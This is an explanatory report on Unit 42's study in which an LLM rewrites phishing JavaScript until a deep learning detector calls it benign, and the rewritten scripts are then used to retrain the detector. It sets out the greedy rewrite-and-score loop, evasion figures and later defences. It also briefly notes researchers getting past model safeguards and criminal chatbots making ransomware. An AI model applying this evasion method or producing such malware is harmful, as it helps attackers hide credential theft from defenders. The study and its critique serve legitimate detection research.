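# Unit 42's study of using large language models to rewrite malicious JavaScript

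## Malicious JavaScript and its detection before the study

In December 2024 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a method for disguising known malicious JavaScript. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that can write text and code on request, rewrites a script step by step until a detector classifies it as harmless. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* reports that the company then trained its own detector on the rewritten scripts and raised its detection rate on real attacks by 10%. The work matters because LLMs can disguise old malware much more easily than they can invent new malware, and because the disguised copies are as useful to defenders as to criminals.

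### What JavaScript does on a phishing page

JavaScript is the programming language that web browsers run. A website sends its scripts to the visitor's browser as source code, so anyone can read them. *CASCADE* (2025), a paper on a Google tool that makes disguised scripts readable again, points out that this gives both honest developers and attackers a reason to disguise their code.

Attackers may add a few lines of JavaScript to an ordinary file on a hacked website to send visitors to another site or make them download malware. On a phishing page, which imitates a real login page to collect passwords, scripts can display the fake form and send the attacker whatever the victim types.

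Few phishers write all this themselves, and many use kits, which are ready-made packages of cloned pages and supporting code. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found a lot of copying. The kits typically sent stolen data out by email or through the messaging service Telegram. About 600 of them blocked visitors from listed internet addresses, such as those of security companies and search engines, and 126 used nearly identical lists. Another 284 did not try to evade detection. Ousat and colleagues concluded that so much reuse makes kits predictable and easier to detect. A classifier trained on last year's kits has a fair chance of detecting this year's if the code still looks similar.

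Older phishing detectors looked for login forms and brand logos in a page's HTML, the markup that describes its content. Attackers responded with client-side cloaking, in which they left the incriminating content out of the HTML and had JavaScript add it in the browser. Unit 42's *PhishingJS*, a September 2021 article by Lucas Hu, describes a page that told visitors of unusual activity on their Apple ID account and offered a refund. The page showed no form until the visitor clicked a button to confirm the refund request. Most of its content was encrypted inside one large script, which decrypted it and wrote it into the document after loading. An automated crawler that read the HTML and never clicked would have found very little that looked suspicious. The script was still available to examine, so Palo Alto Networks looked for signs of phishing there.

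### From a script to a verdict

Malicious scripts can be detected by static analysis, which examines a script's text without running it, or by behaviour analysis, which examines what the script does when it runs or when a tool simulates its execution. Behaviour analysis checks which addresses the script contacts, what it inserts into the page, and whether it sends the visitor elsewhere.

Static analysis is fast and cheap, which matters at the scale of the web. Behaviour analysis shows more clearly what a script does, but it costs more, and a script that recognises the test environment can hide its malicious behaviour. Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*, recommend using static analysis to pick out suspicious scripts and then behaviour analysis to determine whether they are malicious. This saves money, but malicious scripts that the static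 filter misses never reach the second stage.

Running static and dynamic analysis side by side avoids this. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) tested the idea on fingerprinting scripts, which recognise visitors by their browsers' distinctive features and are not malware. The researchers collected 21,617 scripts from 1,000 sites and disguised them with four public tools. Static analysis failed on scripts disguised by two of the tools. A combined system, which flagged a script if either method did, stayed above 99% accuracy. That rule works only if both methods rarely flag harmless scripts, because it combines their false alarms.

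A detector here is a machine learning classifier that labels a script malicious or benign. It gives each script a malicious score between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean high confidence that the script is malicious, and its operators choose a threshold above which they act. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages. Suppose a detector scans a million scripts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 9,990 false alarms, about ten for every malicious script. Vendors therefore have strong reasons to keep thresholds high, and an attacker only needs to bring the score just below the threshold.

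### Why disguise and age weaken a detector

Obfuscation makes code harder to read or recognise without changing what it does. Simple forms replace meaningful variable names with gibberish, split text into fragments that the script later joins, or insert dead code, which has no effect on the result. Control flow flattening, a more complex form, breaks up the visible order of a program's steps. Minification strips out spaces and line breaks, mainly to make pages load faster, but it also makes code harder to read. Many legitimate companies obfuscate their scripts to protect their intellectual property, so obfuscation alone doesn't show that a script is malicious.

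Detectors can easily learn otherwise. Ren and colleagues trained four published detectors on scripts as collected, then tested them on fresh scripts before and after applying six obfuscation techniques. The figures for obfuscated scripts are averages over the six techniques.

| Detector | Malicious scripts missed, before | Malicious scripts missed, after | Harmless scripts flagged, before | Harmless scripts flagged, after |
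|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 0.3% | 1.9% | 13.5% | 80.4% |
| ZOZZLE | 0.6% | 10.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| JAST | 0.2% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| JSTAP | 0.5% | 22.3% | 0% | 0.5% |

Obfuscation caused some detectors to miss attacks and others to flag nearly every script as malicious, because a detector can learn to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. When the researchers trained JSTAP on obfuscated malware and unobfuscated harmless scripts, it recognised every obfuscated malicious script but only 14% of the unobfuscated ones. Adding obfuscated examples to both classes fixed the problem as long as the test scripts were obfuscated with the same technique as the training scripts. With a different technique, error rates returned to roughly their earlier levels.

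Obfuscation also reduced detection by commercial products. VirusTotal is a service that scans a submitted file with many vendors' security engines and shows each verdict. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, it uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services, and passes results to the participating vendors, who use them to improve their systems. Ren and colleagues submitted 1,462 malicious scripts and tracked the results from eight of the more accurate engines. On average, these engines missed 0.8% of the scripts as collected. After obfuscation, they missed between 34% and 50%, depending on the technique. Minification alone raised the rate to 34%.

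This conflicts slightly with Unit 42's claim in the December 2024 study that defenders can easily fingerprint and reliably detect the output of off-the-shelf obfuscation tools, because the tools change code in predefined ways. Both may be true, since recognising the output of a well-known tool is easier than deciding whether the script underneath is malicious. A vendor that blocked every obfuscated script would also block many legitimate websites.

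Detectors become less accurate over time, even when attackers don't deliberately disguise their code, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Phishers add features, swap services and tidy their code, sometimes to evade detection and sometimes as routine development. Each change makes their scripts less like the detector's training examples. Harmless code changes too, which can cause new false alarms.

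### PhishingJS and IUPG

The December 2024 study gives two examples of detectors that the rewritten JavaScript had to evade. Palo Alto Networks presented both in September 2021.

The company built PhishingJS to counter client-side cloaking. Its developers trained a deep learning model on about 120,000 phishing scripts and 300,000 benign ones, and kept collecting scripts from newly discovered phishing pages. The model learned patterns from these examples, whereas older machine learning systems relied on experts to choose which features of a script might be suspicious. It scores each script on a page, and the company uses a set of thresholds to decide whether to list the address as phishing. It gave 0.99998 to a fake Dropbox page that showed its login form only after a click, and 1.00000, after rounding, to a fake SharePoint page generated entirely by a single script.

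Unit 42 credited the model with roughly 15,000 additional phishing detections a week. That figure is useful to customers, but it doesn't show how many phishing pages the model missed. Hu wrote that heavy obfuscation alone could lead the model to give a high score. In 2021 this was probably reasonable, since so many phishing scripts were heavily obfuscated. But Ren and colleagues later found the same reliance on obfuscation in academic detectors, and it does not help detect malicious code that looks like ordinary programming.

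The other detector, Innocent Until Proven Guilty (IUPG), was developed in response to a different problem, the append attack, in which an attacker surrounds malicious code with a large amount of benign content, for instance by hiding a few lines inside a popular JavaScript library. Unit 42's *The Innocent Until Proven Guilty Learning Framework Helps Overcome Benign Append Attacks* reports that the company's conventionally trained detectors were well over 99% accurate on their test set, but that adding 10,000 characters of random benign content to malicious scripts flipped the verdict to benign more than half the time. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector, and benign JavaScript is free and plentiful.

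This happens because training rewards a conventional classifier for using any pattern that separates malicious from harmless code, including patterns typical of harmless code. If a file contains enough of those patterns, they outweigh the malicious part, even though harmless code elsewhere in a file is not evidence that the file is safe.

Kutt, Hewlett and colleagues (2021), in *Innocent Until Proven Guilty (IUPG)*, therefore changed the training. An IUPG network learns a small library of prototypes, artificial inputs that each represent what some group of malicious scripts has in common. The network turns both the script and the prototypes into points in a mathematical space and measures how far apart they lie. If *f* is the network, *d* the distance measure (also learned) and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ the prototypes, then a script *x* counts as malicious when

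min *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*p*ᵢ)) < *c*

for some cut-off *c*, with the minimum taken over all the prototypes. During training, each malicious script pulls on its nearest prototype, and the two move closer together. Benign scripts push away from every prototype. They have no prototype of their own, on the reasoning that malware has recognisable structure while harmless code can look like anything. A script that lands close to no prototype gets a benign verdict, hence the name.

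In simulated append attacks, networks trained with IUPG changed their verdicts, at best, ten times less often than the conventional network. Unit 42 thought that the strongest defence would combine IUPG with other techniques. From mid-April to mid-May, the company's IUPG models detected more than 130,000 malicious scripts, including redirectors hidden in copies of jQuery, a widely used library.

IUPG protects against benign material added around malicious code, because appended text should leave the script's distance to the nearest prototype about the same. Its design gives much less reason to expect protection against rewriting, which changes the malicious code itself. New variable names, split strings and reworked functions alter the patterns that put the script near a prototype. If these changes move the script far enough away, the detector classifies it as benign by default.

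### What Unit 42 thought of AI-written malware in 2023 and 2024

Rewriting existing malware looked attractive partly because chatbots sold to generate it on demand had disappointed. In the summer of 2023, news outlets reported on chatbots built for criminals, especially WormGPT and FraudGPT, whose sellers promised malware and phishing emails. WormGPT, a paid service reportedly based on the open model GPT-J 6B, closed that August, and its developer conceded in the closing notice that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

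*Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published by the security company Sophos in November 2023, examined four criminal forums and found users who called both products scams. It found only a few attempts to produce malware with LLMs, all at the level of a demonstration. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Sophos warned that four forums cannot represent all criminals, and the more capable ones may have been talking elsewhere. In December 2024, Unit 42 similarly reported that the sellers' claims were largely unsubstantiated and that buyers complained of broken formatting and poor code.

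Unit 42 had also run its own tests, asking LLMs for code that would carry out common attack techniques, one at a time. *The Unit 42 Threat Frontier*, a Palo Alto Networks report dated 16 October 2024, describes the results. The researchers had to get around the models' safeguards to obtain any code. Many of the samples did not work, and those that did were brittle and could perform only a single task. An unskilled user could eventually extract working or nearly working code, but only after many attempts. Unit 42 judged that LLMs "aren’t yet proficient at generating novel malware from scratch" and called the changes in attackers' behaviour evolutionary rather than revolutionary. These findings about 2024 models were soon out of date. By late 2025 Unit 42 was describing WormGPT 4, a successor to WormGPT that produced a functional ransomware script on request.

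The models in the 2024 tests did better when they had a good description of existing malware, which left them far less to make up. The researchers gave one model a published analysis of BumbleBee, a fairly basic program for controlling a hacked web server, and after several tries got an imitation with similar logic and even a similar black-and-yellow interface. The models failed with more complex malware and with source articles that were short on technical detail. Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to also see that LLMs were better at imitating existing malware, and to start producing slightly different versions of it to slip past signature-based detection, which looks for exact traces of code that defenders have already seen.

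## How the model rewrote scripts until the detector was fooled

Unit 42's method uses this strength by giving the LLM working malware to rewrite. The researchers treated the task as adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Here the input was a malicious script, and the wrong answer was a benign verdict from a deep learning detector such as PhishingJS or IUPG.

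### A greedy search

The researchers wrote a set of instructions for the LLM, each describing one kind of change to a script. Unit 42 gives five examples: rename variables, split text strings, insert dead code, remove unnecessary whitespace, and rewrite a function in a different way. A program then ran the following loop on each malicious script.

1. The LLM applies each remaining instruction to the current script, producing one variant per instruction.
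2. A behaviour analysis tool checks every variant, and the program discards any whose behaviour has changed.
3. The detector gives each surviving variant a malicious score.
4. The program keeps the variant with the largest drop in score and crosses its instruction off the list.
5. The loop starts again from that variant and ends when no instructions are left.

This is a greedy search, which takes the best available single step each time and never goes back. It needs far fewer rewrites than trying every order of the instructions. With five instructions, the first round needs five rewrites, the next four, and so on, so a script needs at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. Trying all 120 possible orders would take 325 rewrites per script, even if the program reused the variants that different orders have in common. For 300 scripts, that is 97,500 rewrites instead of at most 4,500, each with its own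 behaviour check and score.

A greedy search can miss good combinations of instructions. An instruction that achieves little alone may work well after another one, but the search may already have taken a different path. A fuller search with the same instructions might therefore have fooled the detector more often.

The published description is also unclear about when the algorithm stops. In the text, it rewrites a script until the script evades detection, but in the listed steps it continues until the instructions run out. Neither version specifies what happens if every variant in a round fails the behaviour check, or if every surviving variant scores higher than before.

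### Checking that the script still works

A variant that gets a benign verdict is useful to an attacker only if it still does what the original did. The researchers checked this with their own behaviour analysis tool, which simulates several possible paths through a script and lists the actions the script could take, including running code it has generated. A variant had to match the original's behaviours and network activity.

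A check like this is necessary because rewriting often breaks code, even without an LLM. In *Anything to Hide*, a study of obfuscated JavaScript on the web, Skolka warned that ordinary obfuscation can change a script's intended behaviour. There are similar warnings beside two of the renaming options in *Options Reference*, the documentation for the popular tool obfuscator.io.

A matching list of behaviours is good evidence that a variant works, but it does not prove that the scripts are equivalent. Suppose a phishing script sends stolen passwords to one server on weekdays and another at weekends. If a rewrite breaks the weekend branch and the tool never simulates a weekend, the variant passes. The tool might also record that both scripts insert a form but fail to detect that the new form ignores what the visitor types. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always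 do the same thing, so testers have to rely on the behaviour they observe.

Telling the LLM to preserve behaviour does not guarantee that it will. Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) gave their model strict instructions to do so, but wrote in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* that these "guide generation rather than provide formal equivalence guarantees".

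Unit 42's success rate would be too high if the checking tool passed broken variants, and too low if it discarded working ones. Unit 42 does not report how many variants the tool rejected, a figure that would have shown how often the LLM damaged the code.

### One phishing script, three steps

Unit 42 follows one real script, taken from a phishing page that stole login details, through the whole process. The baseline detector gave the original a very high probability of being malicious. The search first removed whitespace, then split strings (cutting a web address into two pieces), and finally renamed variables, changing `strMainDomain` to `a`, for example. How random the new names look depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies.

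The study calls the first step's effect on the score "very slight", which is true on a scale from 0 to 1. Near 1, however, even a large change in the detector's confidence can appear as a tiny change in the score. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. For a score *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5. The odds and log-odds below are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the study.

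| Script | Malicious score | Odds that it is malicious | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99999976 | 4.2 million to 1 | 15.2 |
| Whitespace removed | 0.99843687 | 640 to 1 | 6.5 |
| Strings split | about 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 2.3 |
| Variables renamed | 0.0076 | 1 to 130 | −4.9 |

The three steps lowered the log-odds by roughly 9, 4 and 7, so the "very slight" first step had the largest effect on this scale. That step removed whitespace, which legitimate websites routinely do and which doesn't change the program's logic. Its large effect fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that ordinary obfuscation, in which they include minification, helps malicious scripts evade the engines on VirusTotal.

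The search would have chosen the same variants on either scale, since the variant with the lowest score also has the lowest log-odds. These figures don't show how the three techniques compare in general, because renaming came last, on a script that the other steps had already altered, and might have had a different effect on the original. According to the study, the chosen steps and their order vary with the script and the detector.

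Only the last step lowered the score below 0.5. The study doesn't give the detector's threshold. A vendor worried about false alarms might set it above 0.91, in which case the script would have passed one step earlier.

The example also shows how much the search depended on seeing the detector's scores. Unit 42 owned the detector and could see a drop from 0.99999976 to 0.99843687. An outside attacker usually learns only whether a product blocks the page. With a threshold of 0.5, that attacker would have seen "malicious" after each of the first two steps and had no reason to prefer one variant to another. Attackers could train their own detector and hope that variants that fool it also fool the real one. They could also test variants on VirusTotal, but it shares results with participating security vendors, so every test would risk exposing the new variant.

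### How often it worked

The researchers ran the algorithm on "a few hundred" malicious scripts and changed the detector's verdict from malicious to benign for 88% of them. If the sample was 300 scripts, the sampling margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points, so the figure is reasonably precise for scripts like these. Unit 42 does not say how it chose the scripts. It also does not say how many harmless scripts the detector wrongly flagged at the same threshold, which matters because a detector with a very high threshold is easier to evade.

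Several news reports got this result wrong. The title of Vumetric's *AI Could Generate 10,000 Malware Variants, Evading Detection in 88% of Case* (2024) combines two separate experiments. The 88% comes from the few hundred scripts. The 10,000 variants were training data for a later test of the detector, and Unit 42 published no evasion rate for them. The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* correctly attributes the 88% to the company's own classifier but, like Vumetric, presents the 10,000 variants as a product of the evasion work. In *LLM Could Generate Thousands of Malware Variants*, Raywood wrote that the new variants would get past VirusTotal and evade deep learning "models" in 88% of tests, although Unit 42 had reported that figure only for its own model.

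The VirusTotal evidence is more limited. Unit 42 says in its summary that rewriting significantly reduced the number of vendors detecting each sample, but it gives figures for only one, a phishing script. Thirteen vendors flagged the original script, and none flagged the rewritten version, even four days after the researchers uploaded it. Unit 42 took this as a sign of transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one detector tends to fool others too.

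Even here, transfer may not fully explain the result. Some of the 13 engines may have recognised an exact copy of a known file or a particular piece of text, and almost any edit would defeat that kind of detection. Uploading a copy with only the whitespace removed would have helped separate the two effects. The four days are some evidence, because vendors had access to the sample and VirusTotal updates its malware signatures frequently, but access doesn't mean that anyone at those companies looked at this particular script.

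A clean result on VirusTotal also doesn't mean that a real product would let an attack through. VirusTotal says its engines sometimes differ from the commercial versions. Vendors very often configure them for the service, for example with stronger heuristics (rules for spotting suspicious features), cloud connections or test versions of new signatures. These differences would tend to make an engine stricter on VirusTotal than on a customer's computer.

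*A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (2022), however, found that desktop products generally detected more malware than the VirusTotal engines, mainly because those engines did not use cloud-based detection. The testing organisation AV-Comparatives says that online scanners also lack features such as behavioural detection. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) warned that a low detection count doesn't mean that security products would let the malware run.

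Which version does better seems to depend on the vendor. In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (2016), Algaith, Gashi and colleagues sent 3,605 Windows malware files to the VirusTotal and full versions of nine vendors' products over 31 days in late 2013. Seven vendors did better on VirusTotal. The overall gap was small, with 1.3% of checks failing on VirusTotal and 1.5% on the full products.

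None of these comparisons used phishing scripts, where the difference could be larger. A script uploaded as a file arrives without its web page or address, and a browser filter might block a page for its address even if the code looks harmless. Unit 42's example shows that the rewritten file escaped the scanners on VirusTotal, but not whether a victim's security software would have stopped the attack.

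### Did it need an LLM?

Unit 42 argues that LLM rewrites have an advantage over off-the-shelf obfuscation tools because they look more natural. It shows the same code rewritten by an LLM and by obfuscator.io, whose package had more than 180,000 downloads a week. The LLM's version is readable and has comments, while obfuscator.io's is visibly scrambled.

The researchers supported this by measuring text entropy, which is how unpredictable the characters in a text are. The usual formula is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0 bits per character because the next character is always predictable, while "abababab" has 1 bit and "abcdefgh" has 3. Obfuscation tools tend to fill a script with random-looking names and encoded text, which can shift its entropy away from that of ordinary code.

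Unit 42 applied both methods to a random selection of JavaScript from its dataset. The entropy of the LLM's versions stayed much closer to that of the originals, while the tool's versions had more extreme values. This supports the claim that the LLM's output looked more ordinary, at least by this measure. But entropy in its usual form ignores the order of characters, so "aaaabbbb" scores the same as "abababab". A detector that looks for suspicious functions or web addresses could also flag a script with normal entropy. Unit 42 doesn't report how often its detector caught each set of scripts, which would have been a more direct comparison.

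The settings used for obfuscator.io also matter, and Unit 42 does not give them. According to *Options Reference*, the tool by default replaces variable names with strings such as `_0xabc123` and moves text into a separate array, both of which are easy to recognise. It cannot insert dead code without also turning on the text array, so even in a test of "similar" techniques, its output would have an extra recognisable feature that an LLM could avoid.

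The same tool can perform all three steps in the phishing example, with options to put the code on a single line, split strings into chunks, and replace variable names with short ones such as `a`, `b` and `c`. The final version of the script had no spare whitespace and at least one variable called `a`, much like the output of an ordinary minifier, so its drop from 13 detections to none doesn't show the advantage of natural-looking code.

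The case for using an LLM is stronger when the task is to write a function in a different way or invent plausible names and comments, because conventional tools make predefined changes and are poorly suited to this. Unit 42 included such a rewrite among its example instructions but did not report how often the search used it or how much it contributed to the 88%.

The study doesn't report running the same greedy search on the same scripts with obfuscator.io's options in place of the LLM's instructions. That comparison would show how much the LLM contributed to fooling the detector about 88% of the time, and how much was due to the search and weaknesses in the detector. The study also doesn't name the model it used, so other researchers can't tell whether the result required a leading model of 2024 or would have worked with a small one on a home computer.

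### A similar figure for Windows malware

*LLMalMorph* (2025), by Akil and colleagues, reports success rates of up to 91% against a malware classifier. That figure measures something quite different from Unit 42's 88%, though the two numbers are close. Tran and colleagues cite *LLMalMorph* as evidence of what function-level rewriting by LLMs can achieve.

Akil and colleagues worked with the source code of ten Windows programs written in C and C++, including ransomware and password stealers. They used Codestral-22B, an open model that ran on a single graphics card, to rewrite the programs one function at a time under six strategies, such as optimising the code or replacing its encryption libraries. They recompiled the program after each new function, which produced 618 variants. They did not use a detector's score to guide a search. One of the researchers spent 13.67 hours fixing code that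 would not compile, or about 1.3 minutes per variant, whereas Unit 42 designed its algorithm to run without manual help.

The 91% is the highest of 24 success rates and comes from variants of one ransomware program, Babuk, rewritten under one strategy and tested against one classifier, Malgraph. Malgraph had detected only four of the ten original programs, so the researchers could measure evasion only for those four. Across the four programs and six strategies, 15 of the 24 rates were zero, and the unweighted average was about 20%. The variants in each group were successive versions of the same program, each with one more rewritten function. Unit 42's 88% is the stronger result because it is an overall rate across a few hundred different scripts.

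*LLMalMorph* provides more evidence on whether rewritten malware still works. Its researchers compared the sequence of requests that each program made to Windows before and after rewriting, and required a match of at least 96%. Among the variants that fewer VirusTotal engines detected, the share that passed ranged from 20% for one ransomware program to 86% for another, with Babuk at 30%. Many of the variants that looked like successes had probably lost some of the original's functions. Unit 42's model may have broken far fewer scripts, because JavaScript from a phishing page is usually shorter and simpler than ransomware. Its algorithm also discarded the broken scripts that the behaviour tool caught.

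## Retraining the detector on the rewritten scripts

The rewriting method produces scripts that a security company knows are malicious but its detector classifies as harmless. These are useful training examples, so Unit 42 added them to its detector's training data.

### Why rewritten malware helps with training

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples so that a model learns to ignore the alterations. Developers of an image classifier might add mirrored photographs of cats, still labelled "cat", so that the classifier stops relying on which way the cat faces. Unit 42 did much the same with phishing scripts. A variant with new variable names and split strings keeps the label "malicious" because it still steals passwords. A detector that relies on the old names will misclassify the variant, and training then pushes it towards features that the original and the variant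 share.

Choosing the alterations because they fool the model turns this into adversarial training. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, a study of Android malware detectors, describe the goal as

min over *φ* of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; *φ*), *y*) ]

where *x* is a program, *y* its correct label, Δ(*x*) the set of permitted rewrites, *f* the detector with adjustable settings *φ*, and *L* a measure of how wrong its answer is. The inner part finds the rewrite that the detector gets most wrong. The outer part adjusts the detector to do better on such rewrites, averaged over the training programs. Each adjustment changes which rewrites fool the detector, so McFadden and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times. Unit 42 describes only one round.

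The rewritten scripts don't all have to work to be useful for training. Tran and colleagues checked 100 Android functions that their LLM had rewritten and found that 61 were equivalent or nearly equivalent to the originals. Another 25 were meant to do the same thing but contained bugs, and 14 did something different. Training on rewrites like these still improved accuracy. Unit 42 probably had a lower error rate because it checked the behaviour of its rewrites.

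A greater risk is that the detector learns to treat the LLM's style as a sign of malware, just as a detector tested by Ren and colleagues learned to treat obfuscation. Unit 42 mentions adding rewritten malicious scripts to the training data, but not rewritten harmless ones. If the harmless training scripts contained little LLM-written code, the retrained detector might flag ordinary websites whose developers use LLMs. Adding harmless scripts rewritten by an LLM would reduce that risk.

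### A 10% gain on later scripts

Unit 42 collected real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and used an LLM to turn them into 10,000 unique variants. It added these to the training set and retrained the detector. The detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. Unit 42 suggests that the detector may have become less sensitive to the kinds of surface changes that malicious code already undergoes.

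Testing on later scripts is the experiment's main strength, because a detector in use also faces malware that didn't exist when it was trained. If the researchers had split their scripts at random, near-identical copies from one phishing kit could have ended up in both the training and the test data, and the detector could have done well by memorizing them. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that incorrect time splits commonly inflate results in malware research.

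The separation may not have been complete, because the LLM's own training data could have included code from after 2021, and its rewrites might then reflect later coding habits. Unit 42 also gives one figure for the whole period from 2022, so readers can't see whether the gain shrank over time. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

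The "10%" is also ambiguous, because Unit 42 doesn't say whether it means a relative increase or an increase of 10 percentage points. It doesn't give the baseline either. If the old detector caught 70% of the later scripts, a relative increase would bring that to 77%, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 80%. The share missed would fall from 30% to 23% or 20%. Since no detection rate can exceed 100%, the old detector must have missed at least 9% of the later scripts under either reading.

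### The missing false alarm rate

Unit 42 doesn't report how many harmless scripts the retrained detector flagged, so some of the gain could have come from flagging more scripts of every kind. In the earlier example of a million scripts, a gain of 10 percentage points would catch 100 more attacks, but a one-point rise in the false alarm rate would add almost 10,000 false alarms.

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) found a trade-off of this kind in MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs from their raw bytes. To simulate the early days of a malware family, Rullo trained MalConv on five of the family's samples along with the other families, then tested it on the family's ten newest samples. Rullo did this for each of 57 families, and MalConv caught 510 of the 570 test samples.

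For the 23 families with at least one miss, Rullo retrained the network on 50 synthetic examples each. Phantomware creates these examples by taking points that represent harmless programs in the network's internal numerical representation and moving them towards malware. This avoids having to build and test working programs. The detection rate across all 57 families rose from 89% to 98%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family.

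Rullo also tried a method closer to Unit 42's, using 11 evasion techniques to make variants of real malware and retraining MalConv on them. For 18 of the 23 families, this improved detection about as much as Phantomware did. The result supports Unit 42's finding that training on evasive variants helps a detector catch real malware that appears later. However, the false alarm rate exceeded 10% for three families.

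False alarms don't always increase. In three of the four neural network designs that Tran and colleagues tested, every version of LLM-based augmentation reduced the share of harmless apps mistaken for malware. In the fourth, most versions raised it slightly. Their method altered training apps of every class, including harmless ones, which may have helped limit false alarms.

The number of variants is a poor guide to their value. For one family in Rullo's tests, MalConv caught all ten test samples with five variants from one technique, but only four with 49 much less diverse variants from another. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports that adding more adversarial samples could undo an earlier improvement. Unit 42's 10,000 variants may have been very diverse, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many original scripts they came from.

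### LLM rewriting against random noise

Unit 42 doesn't compare its LLM variants with augmentation that takes less compute, such as renaming variables with a simple program. Tran and colleagues made a similar comparison for Android apps. They represented each app as a network of functions linked by their calls to one another, and described each function by 1,024 numbers derived from its code. Their classifiers then labelled each app as harmless or as a member of a particular malware family.

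One classifier was 94.7% accurate on ordinary test apps but only 34% accurate on 100 apps rewritten by Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The paper highlights this fall of "over 60%". When Google's Gemma 4 did the rewriting, accuracy fell only to 87%, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the LLM. These figures aren't evasion rates, because a classifier that assigns an app to the wrong family may still have detected it as malware.

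The researchers retrained the classifier with several kinds of augmentation. The alternative to LLM rewriting that took the least computation added random noise to the numbers describing a function, so creating each example needed no LLM. If *a* is the original list of numbers and *u* is a random direction, the altered version is *a* + *ku*. The researchers chose *k* to give a fixed similarity to *a* that matched the typical effect of LLM rewriting.

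| Augmentation used in training | Accuracy on apps rewritten by Phi-4-mini | Accuracy on apps rewritten by Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 87% |
| Randomly deleting functions | 39% | 90% |
| Random noise, applied to any function | 43% | 96% |
| LLM rewriting of single functions | 43% | 94% |
| LLM reorganisation of groups of functions, best version | 44% | 95% |

Against Phi-4-mini, the best LLM method recovered 10 percentage points and random noise recovered nine, a difference of one app out of 100. Against Gemma 4, noise did slightly better. With so few apps, each Phi-4-mini figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, although testing every method on the same apps makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

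Tran and colleagues also tested unmodified apps that differed from the training data, averaging three training runs for each method. The best method for each of the four network designs improved accuracy by 2 to 5 points, and for two of the designs that method was a form of random noise. Standard deviations between runs were as high as about 5 points, so many of the differences between methods may be due to chance. LLM rewriting had a clearer advantage when the researchers updated an existing classifier with only a few new samples.

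Random noise could therefore have provided much of the benefit in the Android tests. The same may be true of Unit 42's 10% gain, but JavaScript is different enough that only a direct comparison would settle it. LLM variants could work better than noise on JavaScript because they are more varied. Ren and colleagues found that training on one obfuscation technique gave little protection against others, and an LLM can change a script in ways that no single obfuscation tool can.

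### Would the rewriting attack still work?

Unit 42 tested the retrained detector on real scripts from later years, so the 10% gain measures resistance to ordinary change over time rather than to LLM rewriting. Unit 42 doesn't report running the rewriting algorithm again to see whether its 88% success rate fell.

Good ordinary performance and resistance to disguised malware don't always go together in a detector. McFadden and colleagues followed seven Android detectors for three years after training and compared several ways of maintaining them. They measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. They also recorded how often an automated attack could disguise malware that the detectors had originally caught.

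| Retraining | F1 score over three years (out of 100) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly, on newly labelled apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Once, before the three years, on evasive variants | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| On evasive variants first, then monthly on new apps and new variants | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Monthly retraining on new apps made the detectors much better at recognising later malware but left them almost as easy to fool as before. Training on evasive variants nearly stopped the attack but raised the three-year score by only 2.8 points, and it lowered the first-month score by 5.6 points. The small long-term gain fits Unit 42's result, and the first-month drop shows why a company should also check performance on current data.

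The attack in that comparison had learned its strategy earlier and did not adapt to the retrained detectors. In a separate test with new attacks, the results depended on how the researchers had produced the training variants. Against detectors trained on variants from a greedy search, the kind of search Unit 42 used, a new greedy attack succeeded 36% of the time and McFadden and colleagues' own attack 62%. Training on the more varied output of their own attack reduced these rates to 16% and 10%. They attributed the weaker results to the greedy search concentrating on a small set of modifications. Unit 42's variants may be less repetitive, because an LLM can carry out the same instruction in many ways.

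Protection also weakened when attackers could use modifications left out of the detector's training. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against half of the available modifications. Their attack succeeded 9% of the time when limited to that half and 91% of the time with the full set. This matters for LLM rewriting because an attacker can easily ask for a kind of change that the defender never included in training.

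*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports a similar limit in Windows malware detectors. Training against an attack that rearranged a program's control flow reduced that attack's success rate from 13% to 5%. A second attack, which altered the detector's numerical input directly, still worked every time. This attack is a much less realistic threat because it required full access to the detector, but the result shows how specific the protection was.

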